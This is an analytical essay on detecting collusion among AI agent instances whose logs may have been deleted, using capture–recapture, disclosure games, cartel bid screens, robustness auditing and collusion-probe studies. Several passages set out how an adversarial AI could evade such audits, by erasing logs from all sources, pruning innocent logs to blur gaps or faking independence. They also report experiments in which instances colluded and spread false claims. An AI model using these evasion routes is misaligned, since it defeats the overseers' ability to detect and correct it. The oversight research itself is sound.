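An investigator with two incomplete copies of the same messages can use their overlap to estimate how many messages are missing from both. Ecologists first used this method, capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose source A holds n₁ messages, source B holds n₂, and m appear in both. If B's losses are unrelated to A's, B should hold about the same fraction of A's messages as of all N messages:

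m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

Rearranging gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose that 1,000 messages existed and an adversary erased 100 of them from both sources. Each source independently kept 90% of the other 900, so each list holds 810 messages and the two lists share 729. The estimated total is 810 × 810 / 729, or 900. The investigator has 891 different messages and concludes that only nine, or 1%, are missing. In fact 109, or 10.9%, are missing, and the 100 that the adversary erased have no effect on the estimate.

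Using that 1% as the deleted share would produce a badly wrong range. If 90 of the 891 surviving messages show coordination, the investigator would put the true rate between 10% and 11%. But if the adversary erased only messages that showed coordination, the true rate is at least 19%.

The estimate fails because the two sources are not independent. A message missing from one is much more likely to be missing from the other. Researchers who count people from overlapping lists often face a milder version of this problem. In cancer research, for example, death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include severe cases, so people missing from one list are more likely to be missing from the other, and the estimated total is too low.

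*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces how statisticians have relaxed the assumption that lists are independent, which dates to an 1896 paper by Petersen. Fienberg's 1972 model for several lists lets them depend on one another but typically assumes that the interaction among all the lists at once is zero. Other researchers assume that two lists are independent only among people with the same recorded characteristics. This can correct for lists that cover different regions, for example.

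Researchers also use overlapping lists to count people killed in wars. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, cite a study of casualties in the Syrian conflict. The study's model places a probability distribution on the unknown dependence between lists instead of setting it to zero, so the estimate depends partly on the distribution the researchers choose.

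None of these methods would reliably account for the 100 erased messages. If the adversary also erased them from a third source that independently kept 90% of the other messages, the model without the three-way interaction would again estimate 900 messages. Comparing messages from the same sender or hour would not help, because the erased messages had no chance of appearing in any source.

Sun and colleagues instead calculate a range for the total. The number of cases missing from every list could be anything from zero upwards, so they limit how strongly the lists can depend on each other. One of their measures of this dependence is an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a message is in source B when it is in source A with the odds when it is not in A. In the example, the total is 891 plus nine times this ratio.

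| Odds ratio between the sources | Estimated total | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 900 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 918 | 2.9% |
| 12.1 (the true value) | 1,000 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 1,791 | 50.3% |
| No limit | No upper limit | Up to nearly 100% |

An investigator who allowed ratios from 1 to 3 would therefore report a total between 900 and 918, a range that excludes the true total. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) applies a similar idea to more lists by capping the most complex interaction among them. In both methods, the cap has to come from outside the lists.

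A suitable cap is harder to choose when the sources are more complete. If each source had kept 99% of the 900 messages that the adversary did not delete, the estimate would still be 900, but the true odds ratio would be about 1,100. An investigator used to accidental losses might never consider such a large value.

The method works much better if the adversary can reach only one source. Suppose it erased the 100 messages from A alone, and B kept a random 90% of all 1,000. A then holds 810 messages, B holds 900, and they share 729. The estimate is 810 × 900 / 729 = 1,000, the true total. Targeted deletion from A does not bias the estimate here because B's losses are unrelated to it. METR relied on a related comparison in the Hugging Face case when it traced sampled messages between the board and the transcripts.

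The investigator also has to recognise when the same message appears in both sources. In the original example, if 5% of the 729 shared messages failed to match, the estimate would rise from 900 to 947. An adversary able to alter messages slightly could therefore inflate the estimate as well as hide deletions from it.

### What an adversary would have to control

The table compares these sources by the access an adversary would need to make each one misleading.

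| Source of the cap | What the adversary would have to control |
|---|---|
| Launch register | The register, or a way to start instances without it |
| Sequence numbers | The log file |
| Billing total | The provider's meter, or an account that the bill does not cover |
| Forward-secure hash chain | The log file, to remove the tail unless the log is closed |
| Outside commitments | The machine before it commits an event, or the parties that hold the commitments |
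| Two overlapping sources | Both sources |

A register and outside commitments give the most protection against instances that can edit their own logs, but the operator has to set them up before anything goes wrong. An investigator who arrives afterwards may have only a bill or a second copy of the messages.

An investigator can combine several checks into one range. Suppose the register in the running example shows that 100 logs are missing, and 40 of the 810 surviving logs that look innocent stop short of their last outside commitment. The investigator should treat all 140 as unknown, which gives a range of 9% to 23%. If a gateway carried all communication between instances, and its records show that 30 of those 40 logs belong to instances that contacted no others, the upper limit falls to 20%.

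### What record-keeping rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it belongs to.

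Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. On that reading, a provider could meet the requirement with a log that has only one writer, leaving investigators no independent record to check it against.

Technical standards may add detail. In September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A working draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents but creates no legal duty. Its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient, which an investigator would need to establish who worked with whom.

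## Gaps and actions as evidence when messages are gone

A register or an outside commitment can show how many records are missing, but not what they contained. An investigator can sometimes infer part of the contents from the deletion itself, or from actions that left traces the adversary could not reach.

### When a missing log counts against its owner

Suppose an investigator asks five instances for their logs, which contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 suspicious entries. An instance can withhold its log but cannot alter it, and each wants to look as innocent as possible. If all five refused, the investigator would assume that each log had the average, two entries. The instances with zero and one would then look more innocent by handing over their logs. The average among the other three is three, so the instance with two hands over its log, and then the instance with three does so for the same reason.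 Only the instance with four gains nothing by handing over its log, and the investigator can infer that it has four entries without seeing it.

Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, applying it to sellers deciding what to reveal about their goods. In the running example, the argument would put the true rate at 19%, the top of the range, because an instance whose log showed no collusion would have kept it.

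The argument fails if some logs are missing by accident. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people with bad news can then stay silent and pass for people who have nothing to disclose. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) gives a simple version in which a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Those with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean pays everyone who shows nothing 50, the average for the two silent groups. That is less than the professors without evidence are worth on average, but well above the 30 that full unravelling would imply.

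An instance can also lose its log by accident, for example when a container reset wipes its working files. In the running example, suppose the operator knows from earlier runs that accidents destroy 5% of logs, whatever they contain. If the adversary deleted no innocent logs, the 810 that survive are about 95% of the original number, so there were about 853. The other 147 instances coordinated, and the true rate is 14.7%. If the adversary did delete some innocent logs, there were more than 853 of them and the true rate is lower. Knowing the accident rate therefore reduces the upper limit from 19% to 14.7%, apart from chance variation, and leaves the lower limit at 9%. With an accident rate of 2%, the upper limit would be 17.3%.

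Hart and colleagues also ask whether the dean could learn more by announcing a pay policy in advance. To persuade professors with bad evidence to reveal it, the dean would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing, even though they are worth less. This would reduce accuracy by more than the extra information would improve it, so the best policy gives the same salaries as before. Hart and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever people can reveal all or part of their genuine evidence, always want a higher reward, and slightly prefer to tell the whole truth when the reward is the same.

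By the same logic, an investigator whose only aim is to judge each instance accurately would gain nothing by promising to treat a confession more gently than a missing log. The theorem does not cover an investigator who wants confessions for another reason, such as finding the rest of a group. It also assumes that everyone wants to push the judgement in the same direction. When Hart and colleagues change the example so that a professor with bad evidence prefers a middling salary, announcing a policy in advance does help the dean. An adversary who might want to either hide or exaggerate coordination would violate the same condition.

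Similar caution applies to logs with selected entries. In another version of the example, a few professors have both good and bad evidence and show only the good. Professors with only good evidence are worth 102, but the dean pays 90 to everyone who shows good evidence, because one in five of them is hiding bad evidence and is worth only 42. If an instance could edit its own log, an investigator should likewise give less weight to an entry in which the instance refused to join a plan.

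### What US courts infer from lost records

Courts face the same problem when a party to a lawsuit loses evidence. They may draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the lost evidence would have hurt that party. Hart and colleagues use their theorem to argue that courts should be free to draw such inferences even from a defendant's silence, which US law forbids.

US federal courts handle lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its present form on 1 December 2015. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that a court can impose sanctions under the rule only if a party should have preserved the information for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the court may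 order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or tell a jury that it may or must presume this, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

The rule requires intent partly for a statistical reason. According to the committee note in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a party that destroys evidence to keep it out of a lawsuit probably expected the evidence to be unfavourable. Even gross carelessness does not support that conclusion, because the lost records could have helped either side. The note therefore rejects a 2002 appeals court decision that allowed adverse inferences for negligence. It also lists losses, such as those caused by a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service or a malware attack, for which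 the rule provides no remedy if the party took reasonable steps to preserve the records.

In *Hubbard v. Crow*, which Mondaq describes, the court applied the requirement that nothing can replace the missing evidence. A defendant asked for an adverse inference over an unedited podcast recording that the plaintiffs had not produced, and the court refused because he had not shown that the recording was impossible to restore or replace. An investigator of AI collusion should likewise look for a second copy of a missing log before inferring anything from its absence.

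Intent is harder to establish when an AI instance deleted the records. In the incident that The Straits Times reported, it was unclear whether OpenAI instances had covered their tracks deliberately, so the evidence would not meet the rule's standard. The rule also depends on the intent of a party to the lawsuit, and an operator whose instances deleted logs against its wishes may not have intended to deprive anyone of evidence.

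### How much a gap should raise suspicion

Courts must decide whether there was intent before they draw an adverse inference, but an investigator can weigh a gap as evidence according to how much more often coordinating instances leave gaps than innocent ones do.

Suppose 10,000 instances ran and 1% of them coordinated. The entries in each log are numbered, and the numbering has a gap in 60% of the logs from coordinating instances and 4% of the logs from innocent ones. Then 60 of the 100 coordinating logs have a gap, and so do 396 of the 9,900 innocent ones. If a log has a gap, the chance that its instance coordinated is 60 in 456, or 13%. That is 13 times the original 1%, but an investigator who accused every instance with a gap would still be wrong 87% of the time.

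The probability that an instance with a gap in its log had coordinated depends heavily on the starting rate. If 10% of the instances had coordinated, a gap would raise the probability to 63%. If only 1% had, a gap could not raise it above about 20%, even if every coordinating log had one, because there would be 396 gaps in innocent logs and only 100 in coordinating ones.

An adversary can defeat this calculation by pruning innocent logs. It doesn't have to remove anything important, since deleting any entry leaves a gap.

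| Innocent logs with a gap | Chance that a log with a gap belongs to a coordinating instance |
|---|---|
| 4% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.7% |

Once 60% of innocent logs have gaps, a gap is not evidence either way, and above that level it is weak evidence of innocence. The adversary would have to prune 5,544 more innocent logs to reach 60%. An investigator who didn't notice the pruning and kept using the old rate of 4% would attribute 13% of the resulting 6,000 gaps, or about 790, to coordinating instances, when the correct number is 60.

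Pruning on that scale is easy to notice, because the investigator expected about 456 gaps. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. If 4% of innocent logs have gaps, 456 gaps imply that 1% of instances coordinated. The same count would imply only 0.1% if the rate in innocent logs were 4.5%, and 1.9% if it were 3.5%. The investigator therefore needs a precise estimate of that rate from records the adversary could not prune, such as those of an earlier run. The 60% is even harder to establish, because it requires past cases where the investigator knows who coordinated and the adversary behaved the same way.

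### Can surviving records reveal a deletion?

Without sequence numbers, a register or a hash chain, an investigator can only look for signs of deletion in the surviving records. Statisticians have studied a version of this problem since the nineteenth century. They call data truncated when only the records within some set of values remain. De, Li and colleagues (2024) recount in *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* how Francis Galton tried to estimate the average and spread of horses' running times from data that left out every horse slower than a cutoff.

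De, Nadimpalli and Servedio (2023), in *Testing Convex Truncation*, give a test for whether data has been truncated. Each record consists of n measurements, which in the original data are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each record, the test squares the measurements and adds them up, then averages these sums across all records. In untouched data, the average is close to n. If somebody has deleted the records far from the centre in any direction, the average is noticeably lower.

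If each log has 100 such measurements and an adversary deletes the 5% of logs with the largest sums, the average sum falls from 100 to about 98.4. With 900 surviving logs, the standard error of the average is about 0.5, so the test would probably detect the deletion.

This test works only because the investigator knows that the original average was 100. If the measurements had originally been 0.8% less spread out, untouched logs would give the same average of 98.4. An investigator who had to estimate the original spread from the surviving logs would have no fixed value to compare them with. The test cannot help with the rate of coordination, because knowing the original distribution of a yes-or-no trait means knowing the true rate. It can help only with other features of the logs, such as their length, whose original distribution the investigator already knows.

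The test also works only if the values that remain after deletion form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The version that uses only the average sum also requires the set to be symmetric, containing the mirror image of each of its points through the centre. For other convex sets, De and colleagues also check whether the average record has moved away from the centre. Deleting every log beyond a certain length leaves a convex set, but the test does not cover deleting a cluster of unusual logs from the middle of the data, which leaves a hole.

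When these conditions hold, the test needs a number of records roughly proportional to n/ε², where ε is the smallest deleted share it must detect. De and colleagues prove that any test needs at least on the order of n/ε records. The best known methods for working out which records are missing need far more, about n<sup>√n</sup>. For 100 measurements, ignoring constants, that is 10<sup>20</sup> records, compared with 100 for detecting the deletion. But if the adversary can mix many convex sets, keeping some records because they fall in one set and others because they fall in another, no finite number of records is enough to detect the deletion.

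De, Li and colleagues extend the idea to other known distributions and other deletion rules. In their simplest case, each record is a list of n independent features, each equally likely to be yes or no. The adversary gives points to individual features, or to combinations of up to d features, and deletes the records whose totals fall below a threshold. The test codes each feature as +1 or −1 and multiplies the features together in groups of up to d. Each product averages zero in untouched data, and deletion moves some of these averages away from zero. For a fixed deleted share, the test needs about n<sup>d/2</sup> records, and no test can work with substantially fewer. With 100 features and ignoring constants, the test needs 10 records if the adversary scores single features, 100 if it scores pairs and 10,000 if it scores groups of four.

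De and colleagues point out that nobody can detect truncation if the deletion rule can be arbitrarily complex, and that detection becomes arbitrarily hard as the deleted share approaches zero. An adversary who reads each log before deciding whether to delete it could follow a very complex rule. An investigator could estimate the original distribution from earlier runs of the same model, but a mismatch might reflect new tasks or a software update instead of deletion.

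### Finding cartels from their bids

Economists who study cartels often have no messages to work from. In a procurement auction, a government asks firms to bid for a contract, and the lowest bid wins if it is below a ceiling called the reserve price. Firms in a cartel agree in advance who will win, and the others bid high on purpose.

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found that Japanese auctions tended to have very few losing bids just above the winning bid. An earlier draft used two sets of data, one of which covered roughly 90,000 auctions. The gap above the winning bid is surprising because bids are usually close together. In a chart in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, most bids differ from the lowest bid by less than 5% of the reserve price.

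Competing firms should not leave such a gap. If a firm knows that rivals rarely bid just above it, it can raise its own bid slightly, still win almost every time and earn more on each contract. A cartel member may pass up this profit to make sure that the firm the cartel chose wins the contract. Chassang and colleagues show that extreme forms of the pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the firms knew about their costs and each other. Their tests also allow for differences between auctions that researchers cannot observe and that change over time.

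The researchers use this reasoning to find the largest share of bidding decisions that could have been competitive. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how such a limit can arise without any messages. Suppose a set of firms won 1,000 auctions and never made a profit of more than 19% of the reserve price. If a firm raises its bids by 1% of the reserve price, its profit on each contract it still wins rises from at most 19% of the reserve price to at most 20%. The increase is profitable unless the firm loses at least one in 20 of its wins. If the firms were competing, at least 5% of their wins must therefore have been by less than 1% of the reserve price. If only 10 of the 1,000 wins were that close, at most 200 can have been competitive, because 10 is 5% of 200. Apart from chance variation, at least 800 were therefore not competitive.

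This bound is of the same kind as the ranges for deleted logs, but it uses different evidence. The government keeps its own records of the bids, so they remain available even if firms destroy their correspondence.

Other screens are based on who wins when bids are nearly equal. Cartels often take turns winning contracts, but competing firms can appear to do so too, because a firm with little unfinished work has lower costs and bids lower. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) separates the two explanations by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. In a competitive auction, chance largely decides between two nearly equal bids, so narrow winners and narrow losers should have similar amounts of unfinished work. *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto) applies this method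 to five countries or states. In Indonesia, narrow winners had significantly less unfinished work than narrow losers, which suggests that firms were taking turns. The researchers estimate that at least about 5% of the country's electronic auctions, and about 3% of all its auctions, were noncompetitive.

Another comparison comes from Japanese government auctions, where firms bid again if no bid met the reserve price. Two competing firms that had almost tied in the first round should be about equally likely to bid lowest in the second. In *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai and Nakabayashi studied such rebids for construction projects from 2003 to 2006 and identified about 1,000 firms whose conduct was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 7,600 projects, close to one fifth of the total.

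### Cartels that adapt to the screens

A cartel that knows about a screen can change its bids to pass it. In the invented example, the firms could arrange for 40 more losing bids to come within 1% of the winning bid, which would make 50 close wins in 1,000. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention and compared them with a control group. The firms' bids no longer failed the researchers' test for bid-rigging, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had changed their bids to conceal it.

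A clean result therefore does not show that collusion has stopped. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) ask in *Screening Adaptive Cartels* whether regulators should use screens at all if cartels can respond to them. They consider "safe tests", which competitive firms almost always pass given enough data, whatever the market conditions. They prove that investigating firms that fail such a test is better than doing nothing. These investigations do not hurt competitive industries or make new forms of collusion possible, and in some settings they make every form of collusion unsustainable.

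Less careful tests could help a cartel. Ortner, Nakabayashi and colleagues note in an earlier draft (2021) that cartels may use a regulator's screen to enforce their agreements. For example, if breaking the agreed pattern would trigger an investigation, members have another reason to follow it.

### What carries over to AI instances

Investigators of AI collusion can also use actions recorded outside the adversary's reach, such as requests in the logs of a server that the instances contacted. But the cartel screens assume that firms want profit, and use that to predict how they would bid without an agreement. Investigators usually can't make a comparable prediction for AI instances, except in tests that define a reward for every action, where they can use regret-based measures. Otherwise, they can run copies of the same model on the same tasks with no way to communicate, and measure how often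 those copies take a given action.

In the running example, suppose an outside server identifies every instance that contacted it, and these include 64 of the 910 instances not already known to have coordinated. Isolated copies contact the server only 3% of the time, so if all 910 had acted alone, we would expect about 27 to contact it. Even if every additional coordinating instance contacted the server, it would take about 38 of them to bring the total to 64. They must all be among the 100 instances with missing logs, because the 810 surviving logs show no coordination. Ignoring chance variation, at least 128 instances therefore coordinated, including the 90 already known, and the range for the true rate narrows from 9%–19% to 12.8%–19%.

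The adversary cannot undo this result by choosing which logs to delete, because the calculation uses the server's records for all 910 instances. But the result depends on the 3% rate at which instances acting alone contact the server. If that rate were 7%, it would account for all 64 contacts, and the lower limit would return to 9%. A broken tool that sent many instances looking for help in the same place could easily raise the rate that much. The isolated copies must therefore face the same conditions as the originals, including any faults.

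Copies of one model are also likely to act alike without communicating, because they share training and often receive similar instructions. Suppose two unrelated programs would each take an unusual step 1% of the time on their own, while two that coordinated would both take it 90% of the time. If both take it, the match is 9,000 times more likely with coordination than without it. Suppose instead that the two are copies of a model that takes this step 80% of the time. Without contact, both would take it 64% of the time, so the match is only about 1.4 times more likely with coordination. An investigator who treated the copies as unrelated would greatly overstate the evidence for coordination.

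Experiments on AI collusion do not yet remove this difficulty. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments used teams built on a single model, and the researchers inferred collusion from the instances' behaviour, not their intentions. They compared instances that had a private channel with a control group that had only a public one, which accounts for similarities that do not depend on the private channel. But they note that the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

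Dividing work without overlap can be better evidence of coordination than identical behaviour. Suppose 100 instances each independently choose one of 1,000 files to examine, with every file equally likely. On average, about five pairs of instances would choose the same file, and the chance that no pair does is only 0.6%. If the instances are copies that favour the same files, overlaps should be even more common, which makes a perfect division harder to explain without contact. The investigator would first have to rule out an innocent cause, such as a scheduler that gave each instance a different file. Coordinating instances that expected this check could also let about five pairs overlap so that their choices looked independent.

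## Experiments in which the truth is known

An investigator with missing logs cannot check an estimate against the truth, but researchers who start with complete data can delete some of it, repeat the analysis and compare the two results. Others have arranged for AI instances to collude and then tested whether detectors flag the collusion.

### Finding the most damaging deletion

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how few records a researcher would have to drop from a finished study to reverse its conclusion. Trying every combination is impractical. A dataset of 400 records has more than a billion subsets of four, so checking them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

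Their shortcut gives every record a weight of 1 and treats deletion as lowering that weight to 0. It works as follows:

1. Run the original analysis and calculate an influence score for each record, which is the rate at which the result changes as the record's weight changes.
2. Sort the records by score and pick those whose removal should push the result furthest in the chosen direction.
3. Add up their scores to predict the total change, and keep adding records until the predicted change is large enough to reverse the conclusion.
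4. Delete the chosen records and run the analysis again.

When the estimate is an average, a record's influence score is its distance from the average divided by the number of records. In the running example, deleting one incriminating log lowers the observed rate by about 0.1 percentage points, and deleting one innocent log raises it by about a ninth as much.

The prediction in step 3 is approximate because it assumes that each deletion has the same effect whatever else is missing. The second analysis avoids this assumption by measuring the effect of deleting the records together. If the conclusion reverses, it is fragile, but if it holds, deleting a different set of records might still reverse it.

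Broderick and colleagues applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). They compared average business profits between households with and without better access to loans. None of the estimates was statistically significant. The table gives the number of households they had to drop to change each result.

| Country | To reverse the sign | To make the original estimate significant | To get a significant result of the opposite sign |
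|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 14 (1.17%) | 1 | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 1 (0.03%) | 45 | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 6 (0.09%) | 1 | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | 1 (0.01%) | 14 | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | 16 (1.66%) | 2 | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 11 (0.20%) | 2 | 30 (0.55%) |
| Philippines | 9 (0.81%) | 4 | 58 (5.21%) |

The Mexican trial was the largest, with 16,561 households. Better access to loans appeared to lower profits by 4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars. Dropping 15 changed it to a gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55, which readers would take as good evidence that microcredit works. Someone who wanted to show the opposite could have dropped 14 households and reported a statistically significant loss.

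Dropping a small share of the data can also reverse statistically significant results. In a study of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01. Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of each estimate by dropping between 0.3% and 1.2% of roughly 22,000 people. For one outcome, dropping 10 people made the benefit statistically insignificant.

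### Why weak signals are fragile

Whether a small deletion can reverse a result depends mainly on the ratio of signal to noise. The signal, Δ, is how far the estimate would have to move to change the conclusion. The noise, σ, measures how widely the influence scores vary. It is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of records. According to the approximation, dropping a share α of the records can reverse the conclusion only if

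Δ/σ ≤ √(α(1−α))

For small α, this is nearly the same as the earlier limit on how far deletion can move an average. An adversary reaches that limit only if a few records have nearly all the influence.

If the influence scores follow a normal distribution, dropping the most influential 1% of records moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, however many records there are. But the standard error shrinks as the dataset grows. With 1,000 records, the shift is 0.84 standard errors, so it could reverse only a result that was already close to zero. With 100,000 records, it is 8.4 standard errors, enough to reverse a result that most researchers would consider beyond doubt.

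Removing extreme values doesn't solve the problem. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, the original researchers had excluded households with very high consumption. Broderick and colleagues could still make the effect on better-off households insignificant in each of two periods by dropping only three of those households. The effect on poor households was much more robust. To reverse it, they had to drop 3.6% of the records in one period and 6.6% in the other.

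Rankings can be even more sensitive. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to websites where people compare two language models' answers and vote for the better one. The sites turn these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score θ<sub>i</sub> and sets the probability that it beats language model j at 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub>−θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

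On Chatbot Arena, dropping two of 57,477 votes made the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. In each of those votes, one of the top two had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower, and such an unlikely loss counts heavily against the loser. An analyst who looked for tampering only in direct comparisons between the top two would have missed both deletions.

The other rankings varied widely in the share of votes that had to be dropped to swap the top two models. Huang and colleagues had to drop 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena and 61 of 24,469 on Search Arena. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was the most robust of the language-model rankings, requiring them to drop 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and judges explain the difference, but their comparison does not separate this from other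 differences between the sites.

They confirmed every swap by recalculating the ranking, but their method can miss a small set of votes that would also change it. Certifying that no such set exists is harder. In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) used exact optimisation methods to find small sets of records whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient, or to prove that there are none. The proofs remained difficult for regressions with three or more dimensions. In *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) later gave an efficient algorithm that can certify regressions with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of records.

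No such algorithm is needed for a coordination rate, because every incriminating log has the same effect on it. In the running example, an adversary would have to delete at least 48 of the 90 incriminating logs to lower the observed rate from 10% to below 5%.

### Dropping records and restoring them

Broderick and colleagues start with all the records and calculate how the results would change if some were removed, whereas an investigator has only the remaining records and needs to know how the results would change if the missing ones were restored.

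Dropping more logs can give a very different range from restoring the missing ones. Suppose the investigator in the running example tests the 900 surviving logs by dropping another 100. Dropping all 90 incriminating logs and 10 innocent ones gives a rate of 0%, and dropping 100 innocent ones gives 11.3%. But restoring the 100 missing logs gives a rate between 9% and 19%. The first range includes impossible rates and leaves out most of the possible ones.

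When a quantity has no natural limit, an analyst can infer even less from the surviving records. If somebody had removed the one influential household from the Mexican data before publication, an analyst would have found a gain of 0.40 dollars. No test of the other 16,560 households could have revealed that including the missing one would change this gain to a loss of 4.55 dollars, and a household with a larger loss would have changed the result even more.

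An investigator can still use data-dropping on complete logs from an earlier run. It would show which logs most affect a conclusion, and so which ones the operator should copy to a safe place first.

### When messages and actions disagree

Researchers running an experiment with AI instances can decide which instances have the opportunity or the instruction to collude. Nakamura and colleagues used three tasks. In the first, instances represent hospital departments that schedule patients, while another instance, the provisioner, distributes supplies. In the second, instances act for software engineers, and each claims at most one piece of work. In the third, instances arrange meetings around people's other commitments.

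Each task has a scoring rule, so the researchers can calculate an instance's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while everyone else's actions stayed the same. For instance i, whose reward is r<sub>i</sub>, this is

regret<sub>i</sub> = (highest r<sub>i</sub> available, given the others' actions) − (actual r<sub>i</sub>)

The action measure described earlier, called the coalition advantage, is the average regret outside the suspected group minus the average regret inside it. If two suspects could each have earned 1 more point and the other instances could each have earned 4 more, the advantage is 3.

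In the experiment with a private channel and no instruction to collude, the researchers ran each of the 19 models ten times with the channel and ten times without it. On average, the channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the change could easily be due to chance. The conversations therefore looked more collusive with the channel, but there was no reliable change in what the instances did. In a longer test of GPT-4.1-mini, with 50 pairs of runs, the advantage rose significantly, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose that model after it had already shown a large effect.

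When the pair was told to maximise its joint reward, the conversation score rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models, and the coalition advantage also rose in 15. But pairs did not gain noticeably more in the models whose conversations became more collusive.

A group may plan to collude and fail because it lacks the means. In the hospital task, groups that included the provisioner usually achieved their aims, but groups of departments often controlled too little to do so. Colluding instances of the model Kimi K2 had better actions available but did not take them, and they gained little even when they moved first. In the meeting task, colluders spread a false claim that somebody was unavailable. As the number of colluders grew, more instances believed the claim, but the overall quality of the schedule changed less.

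Deleting records can make regret impossible to calculate exactly. Suppose that, judging by the remaining logs, one instance could have earned 4 more points by claiming a different piece of work. If another instance had already claimed that work and its log is missing, the first may have had no better option, so its true regret could be zero.

The calculation also requires knowing which pair to suspect. Nakamura and colleagues chose the pair themselves, but an investigator in the running example would have to examine all 499,500 pairs. A test that wrongly flags one innocent pair in 1,000 could produce about 500 false suspects.

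The conversation score is also imperfect. Three people rated 36 transcripts, and the language model's scores agreed with their ratings about as well as an individual rater's did. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the median human rating ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the question. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order.

### What collusion probes detect

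Detectors can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. Earlier studies had reported almost perfect results for probes, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that they mostly detected whether an instance had been told to collude, not whether it had decided to comply.

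In the main experiment, committees of three to eight instances discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between the option the evidence supported and a target option. In 1,000 committees, some members received a secret instruction to push the target option. In 412 of these, every instructed member voted for it. In another 300 committees, the chosen members received the same instruction and a note saying they had decided not to go along, and they then refused to take part.

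Mohsin and Rahman measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They identified three ways earlier tests could mislead.

When tested after the vote, a rule that only checked for votes for the target option scored 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. The scores of two language models that read the discussions fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when the models had to judge before the vote.

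A test for collusion can also end up detecting the instruction instead. In earlier tests, every colluder had received the instruction and no honest instance had. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on instances split this way, and it scored 0.46 at distinguishing colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. Their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, and 19% of instances with no special instruction.

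If those rates held in a run of 1,000 instances where 40 colluded and 60 refused, the detector would flag about 257 instances, of which only 35 had colluded. An investigator counting coordination should exclude the refusers, because they did not act jointly with anyone.

Third, comparing probes with detectors that read only the public discussion can make the probes look better than they are. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a detector given the option each member publicly supported in each round caught only 5% of attempts when set to flag 1% of the other committees. The best probe caught 86%, largely because the activations contained traces of the secret instruction.

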